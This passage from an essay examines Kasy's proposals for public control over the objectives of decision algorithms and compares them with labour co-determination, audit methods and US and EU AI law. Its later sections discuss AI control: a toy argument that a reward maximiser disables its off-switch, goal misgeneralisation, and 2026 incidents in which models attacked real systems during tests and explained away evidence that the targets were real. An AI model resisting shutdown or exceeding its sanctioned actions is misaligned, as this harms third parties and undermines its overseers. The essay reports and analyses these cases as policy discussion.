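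This supports Kasy on a technical point, since it shows that developers can turn public input into part of a training objective without making the model noticeably less capable. But it gave the public only modest power. Participants voted on about 34 statements each and never met to deliberate, and Anthropic's staff edited the results and decided what to do with them. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, in which more than 1,000 people around the world judged how its models should behave, and then revised parts of its rules. Both companies could have ignored the answers, and neither company asked the public about anything that would have cost it much money.

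### Workers' rights in Germany

German firms are a better test of what happens when a company has to share control, because their workers have had legally binding rights for decades. Until 1994, the law required stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform that year exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but existing ones kept the requirement. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded shortly before and after the change. They found that worker seats had no effect on wages or on labor's share of income. If anything, firms with worker seats invested more.

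This suggests that worker representation neither scares off investment nor changes what the firm pursues. Shareholders' representatives can still outvote workers who hold a third of the board's seats. In a later review of the evidence, Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy found zero or small positive effects, and suggested that the rights may give workers too little authority. That fits Kasy's insistence on binding decisions, although it doesn't show that stronger rights would work better.

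Works councils, which employees elect at their own workplace, come closer to Kasy's proposal. A German employer with a works council needs its consent before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. This gives workers influence over data collection, which is half of what Kasy asks for. But works councils represent only employees, not self-employed couriers or rejected applicants.

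### Checking the effects on people's lives

Once a council has changed an objective, somebody has to find out whether people are better off. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, set out a procedure for this. The auditor first settles which outcome matters (income, say, or days in jail), how to combine it across people, and which population to consider. The authors call these normative choices, so they seem a natural job for the council. The auditor then estimates

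Δν ≈ α · average of [Δw(X) · e(X)]

Here ν is the chosen measure of welfare or inequality. Δw(X) is the change in the probability that the algorithm makes a particular decision about someone with features X, and e(X) is the estimated effect of that decision on ν for such a person. The average is over the people the algorithm covers, and α is their share of the whole population of interest.

For the delivery platform, let ν be couriers' average weekly earnings, so α is 1, and let the decision be to put a courier on a low pay rate. That rate costs a full-timer $30 a week and a part-timer $4. A new objective cuts the share of full-timers on the low rate from 60 to 20 percent, so they gain an average of $12 each. It also raises the share of part-timers on the low rate from 20 to 30 percent, so they lose an average of 40 cents each. The average courier gains 0.2 · $12 − 0.8 · $0.40 = $2.08. The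 change is an improvement by this measure, but the part-timers could vote it down by four to one, as the healthy majority could in the insurance example.

The choice of measure can reverse the judgment of an algorithm. Kasy and Abebe illustrate this with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Under a common test, such a score is fair if Black and white defendants with high scores reoffend at the same rate. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical versions, one that lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' scores by a point, and one that predicted reoffending perfectly.

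| Scores | Black–white gap in reoffending among high scorers | Black–white gap in average jail time | Spread of jail time (middle half of defendants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 12 points | 12.2 days | 23.8 days |
| Actual | 4 points | 23.5 days | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | 0 points | 23.0 days | 59.9 days |

From the top row to the bottom, the scores become fairer by the standard test, while jail time becomes more unequal. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the first two rows and then barely changes. The large increase in the overall spread of jail time comes with perfect prediction. These estimates rest on an assumption the authors call strong, that defendants with the same recorded features got higher or lower scores more or less at random.

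An online platform could avoid that assumption by running an experiment, as platforms routinely do. An outside auditor would need the platform's cooperation, or a law that compels it. Kasy mentions unions, civil society organizations and policymakers as possible auditors but doesn't settle who would pay them or guarantee their access. The method also works less well when one person's treatment affects other people. If better pay draws more couriers onto the road, for example, each may get fewer orders.

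An audit can only cover what somebody measures, a limit Kasy takes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. His example is an employment agency whose algorithm maximizes the share of its job proposals that lead to employment. If job seekers face penalties for refusing a proposal, the agency can do well on that measure by placing people in jobs below their skills, which lowers their wages over time. Kasy argues that letting the algorithm infer people's goals from their behavior, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning, doesn't solve the problem, because it can adjust the weights on things the system measures but can't add things it doesn't. For example, couriers' measured earnings might rise because the algorithm sends them down faster, more dangerous roads. A council can follow Kasy's advice to avoid powerful optimizers in such cases only if it has the power to reject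 a system outright.

### Getting the laws passed

Companies have little reason to accept any of this voluntarily. Kasy therefore relies on what he calls agents of change, people with both an interest in redirecting AI and some leverage over profits. In the 2024 paper, these include workers, who can strike; journalists and campaigners, who can draw public attention and organize boycotts; and governments and courts, which can tax, regulate and hear lawsuits. The aim is to make harmful objectives unprofitable. The shop owner whose scheduling software earns an extra $100 a week would do better to drop it if it created a 5 percent chance each week of a strike costing $2,500, an expected weekly loss of $125.

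The people most harmed by an algorithm often have the least leverage. AI engineers could do great damage by walking out, but most are well paid and have little to complain about. Kasy concedes that consumers are rarely organized. A rejected job applicant has no work to withhold from the employer and may never buy its products, so applicants depend on journalists, courts and legislators to take up their case. Pressure on profits also does little to change the objectives of a police force or an immigration agency.

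On the podcast, Kasy connects this to his research on basic income and job guarantees. He thinks both should give people an unconditional alternative to a bad situation, which strengthens their position even if they never use it. Union activists are often skeptical of basic income, and he suggests they think of it as an "unlimited, tax-financed strike fund." Couriers who could live without the platform for a few months could demand a council from a much stronger position. But a government that could pass a basic income could surely also pass a disclosure law, so pursuing basic income first would hardly be quicker.

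Many readers will doubt that Western democracies, in their present state, can carry out these proposals. Kasy answers that many of those democracies' problems come from people's lack of real control over their lives, and that control over the algorithms at a school, workplace or police department would restore some of it. He told the Stone Center that such local questions are less partisan than what Facebook should show its users. This is plausible for a question like how much a courier is paid, but he cites no evidence, and American school boards have had many partisan fights.

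Some of Kasy's program could be adopted without legislation. A union that can credibly threaten to strike could get disclosure and a council written into its contract with a single employer. That would help current employees, but job applicants would still need a law.

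## How do the proposals differ from mainstream AI governance?

The AI laws that American states have passed for the largest developers do little to help job applicants, because those laws address catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

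SB 53 protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

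A delivery platform's pay algorithm falls outside all three laws because the model is far too small and they don't cover the kind of harm it causes. If the algorithm cost a million couriers $1,000 a year each, the total loss would be $1 billion, but it would be made up of millions of small underpayments. Even frontier developers can still choose what their models optimize, and they write their own frameworks, including the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous.

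The EU AI Act covers much more of what worries Kasy. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and attaches its main duties to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, managing workers, school admissions, credit scoring, health insurance pricing and policing. The bans have applied since February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for the high-risk uses listed here were due to apply in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

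Once those duties apply, the developer of a hiring tool must manage its risks, check its training data and keep technical documentation. The documentation must state what the system optimizes for, which is almost exactly the disclosure Kasy wants, but the developer keeps it for regulators, and applicants have no right to read it. Developers must also register most high-risk systems in a public database, so EU lawmakers could meet much of Kasy's demand by requiring the public entry to include the objective. Giving applicants a share in choosing the objective would require a new law.

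| | What it regulates | Who chooses the objective | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasy's proposals | Automated decisions that affect people in important ways | The people affected | The objective |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | The developer | Safety framework, serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | Risky uses, general-purpose models | The company, outside banned uses | The objective, but only to regulators |
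| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Recommender systems on online platforms | The platform | Main parameters and reasons for their importance |
| Platform Work Directive | Algorithms that manage platform workers | The platform, after consultation | Main parameters and their importance |

### The laws closest to Kasy's proposals

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to state in plain language the "main parameters" of systems that recommend or rank content, such as social media feeds. These must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, considered this some progress because details about how recommendations work were still scarce.

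A platform can disclose a parameter without disclosing the objective behind it. Suppose a feed ranks posts by the predicted chance that a user will like them plus five times the chance that the user will reply. The platform has to disclose that replies count most and give a reason, which might be that replies are a sign of interesting conversation. But it could leave out that it tried 50 weights and kept the one that sold the most advertising. Kasy's rule would require it to disclose that the goal was to sell advertising.

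Article 27 also gives users no collective say. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch easily. The largest platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, according to the European Parliament's summary of the act. A user who takes that option changes only her own feed, but if she objects to a feed because it stirs up anger during an election, she needs other people's feeds to change too.

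The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, comes closer to what Kasy wants because it covers the couriers and drivers he often writes about. The text on EUR-Lex requires platforms to tell workers which kinds of data an automated system uses to make decisions, how much weight it gives its main parameters, and how workers' own behavior affects the results. Applicants must get this information before the selection starts. The directive also bans some uses of data outright, such as predicting whether workers will unionize or inferring their state of health, and it allows only a human to suspend or close a worker's account.

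The directive's disclosure rules require a platform to state the aim of a system that monitors workers, but not the aim of a system that makes decisions about them. A courier could therefore learn that her record of refused offers affects her pay without learning that the algorithm maximizes the customer's payment minus her pay. In practice, knowing which factors affect her pay may be more useful to her than knowing the aim. If couriers find out that accepting low offers brings more low offers, they can agree to refuse them, and the directive requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other. But it doesn't ban platforms from estimating the least each courier will accept.

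The directive requires platforms to inform workers' representatives and hear their views before introducing or substantially changing an automated system, but it leaves control with the platform, which can go ahead even if the representatives object. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay the reasonable costs of an expert the representatives choose. Representatives of self-employed couriers have a right to information about the systems but not to this consultation.

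The directive would also help a little with the kind of audit Kasy and Abebe propose, because platforms must give representatives figures on average hours and income on request. But in the earlier example, where a new objective raised average weekly earnings by $2.08, the average would not show that four in five couriers had lost money.

An EU directive generally reaches companies through national laws, and most governments are late in passing those required by the platform work directive. All but four member states missed the deadline of December 2, 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and says Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. About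 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) found that about half of the remaining countries were still debating legislation. If governments are this slow to grant rights to information and consultation, binding co-determination looks a long way off.

### Will a system pursue the objective people give it?

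Frontier laws and Kasy's proposals assume different risks. Kasy rejects the fear that AI could slip out of human control. He told the Stone Center that takeover is "not how this technology works" because "it's all about a number that some human picks." He thinks takeover stories serve certain interests by hiding the people who pick that number. In his January 2026 brief, Kasy argues that "boomers," who expect AI to solve everything, and "doomers," who expect it to eliminate humanity, share the same mistaken assumptions: that AI is inevitable, that intelligence is one-dimensional, and that AI will keep improving itself once it passes a human threshold.

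A story can be true even if it suits powerful companies, so a lot depends on Kasy's technical claim. That claim is weak even on his own definition of AI as a machine that maximizes an objective, which he takes from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell starts from the same idea, and he is one of the best-known researchers who worry about losing control of AI.

Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its expected reward is 0.9. If it can disable the switch for a penalty of 0.01, doing so raises its expected reward to 0.99, so a system that maximizes reward will disable the switch, even without a survival instinct. A human chose the reward, but nobody wanted this result. The argument assumes that the system can plan this far ahead and that its objective leaves out the harm. Current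 language models are not pure reward maximizers, so we can't use the example to estimate how likely a takeover is.

A system may also learn something other than the objective its developers trained it on. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran to the right, which had earned just as much reward in training. A citizens' council that chose "reach the coin" as the objective would have had the same problem.

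Tao has this kind of drift in mind in his review of Kasy's book. He agrees that framing AI as a conflict between humans and machines hides conflicts between people, but he argues that opaque systems can be a "relatively autonomous source of risk" even when everybody knows the objective.

### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

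Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed the worst case with stronger hints that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers found no single root cause, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

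The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 test runs, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the seven models tested included some from both Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI concluded that harm can arise even when nobody deliberately misuses a model, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

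In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 attempted the most serious attack. The technical paper that Willison quotes had left unclear how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. Newer models do not all behave better. In Anthropic's replication of one scenario, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from about 80 percent for Mythos 5 to about 30 percent for two later models. But AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out more unsanctioned attack activity in simulations than earlier OpenAI models.

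These incidents count against Kasy's claim that everything depends on which objective a human picks. Nobody involved wanted the attacks, and Anthropic plainly wants the fault fixed. In his terms, they were serious optimization errors. The assigned objective was to find hidden text on a test machine, which hardly anyone would dispute. Even if a council of everyone affected had approved that objective, the model might still have attacked a stranger's computer.

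These cases don't show AI pursuing its own plans either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, so the models were still trying to do what people had asked, but by means nobody had approved. The company's wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Kasy could therefore still be right that most harm from AI comes from systems that work as their owners intend. But if the rare failures could be catastrophic, counting harms would be a poor way to set priorities.

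People also made the decisions that led to these incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models "under deliberately permissive conditions," with access to the internet and without some safety filters. There may be good reasons for that, since a weaker test could miss what a model can do. But the volunteers who maintain open-source software had no say in it. Kasy's argument that affected people should decide applies to such risks as well as to objectives.

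The evidence for Kasy's suspicion that warnings about AI serve the companies is mixed. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for a coordinated, verifiable approach to the pace of AI development, rather than to ask to be left alone. But the state laws that respond to catastrophic risk let the companies write their own safety frameworks, as Kasy would expect when the debate treats the companies as the experts.

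### Public debate and competition with China

Tao also worries that generative AI, which can produce persuasive text, fake media and personalized misinformation, could weaken the public's ability to deliberate "before democratic control even begins." Tao concludes that societies also need to protect the conditions that make democratic control possible.

This threat affects some of Kasy's proposed institutions more than others. A council of 20 people who meet in a room and question experts has some protection. Liquid democracy has less, since a campaign could use thousands of fake accounts to persuade people to delegate their votes to its candidate. Kasy recognizes part of the problem, because he objects to feeds that promote emotional political content. But reforming those feeds democratically requires a public that can deliberate, and the feeds may already have damaged that ability. Tao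 doesn't estimate the size of this effect.

At Kasy's Harvard talk, the economist Dani Rodrik asked how the story of a race with China affects arguments about who should control AI. According to Geyiktepe, Kasy answered that such stories make "contingent choices" look "objectively necessary," and that redistributing control of AI within the United States would not endanger the country's position in the global competition for power.

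For most of the systems Kasy discusses, this seems right. Chinese power doesn't depend on how an American delivery platform pays its couriers. His answer is less clearly right for frontier models, where public control could divert computing power or slow down releases. The scaling formula from Hoffmann and colleagues suggests that giving up a fifth of training compute would raise the reducible part of a model's error by only about 3.5 percent. But the formula is outdated, and six months of deliberation before each release might set a developer back more than the lost compute would.

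In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier points out that Chinese developers have succeeded with smaller, cheaper models that they give away. Their success undercuts the idea that leaving American companies alone to build ever larger models is the only way to compete. Schneier also takes it as evidence that pledges to scale back deployment are futile, which is a problem for safety advocates.

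### Could the two programs be combined?

Schneier argues that societies face separate choices about AI's technical problems and about the economic system around it. Kasy often writes as if attention to the technical problems distracts from the economic choices. He has a point, because politicians' time is limited, but work on either one can help the other more than this suggests.

If a platform asked for the lowest wage each courier will accept, a perfectly aligned pay algorithm would find it. Alignment research does not help the couriers in that case. But if they won a binding vote on the algorithm's objective, they would need a system that reliably pursued the new objective, and tests to confirm that it did.

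Existing laws could be extended to combine Kasy's proposals with mainstream AI governance. In Illinois, auditors will examine how large developers handle catastrophic risk. A legislature could also have auditors check whether a system optimizes what its owner claims, which Kasy's disclosure proposal provides no way to verify. A public body could set the level of risk at which a developer must stop, while engineers estimate whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's experiment with a constitution written by members of the public is a small precedent for using public input in training.

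The programs do differ on openness. Releasing a model's parameters, as the Swiss universities did with Apertus, lets people outside the big companies run and adapt it. Releasing a very capable model this way would also let anyone remove its safeguards, and the developer could not undo the release. Kasy's principle doesn't require open release, since a public body could own a model and keep its parameters secret. That body would need strong oversight, because outsiders could not check what it was doing.

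Different kinds of harm call for different decision-makers. Kasy's councils suit harms that fall on a definable group, such as the couriers of one platform. If a model escaped its developer's control, it could affect anyone with a computer, in any country, and there would be no time to wait for a council to meet. An engineer or regulator would need the power to shut the system down at once, and a public body could then decide whether and on what terms to restart it.
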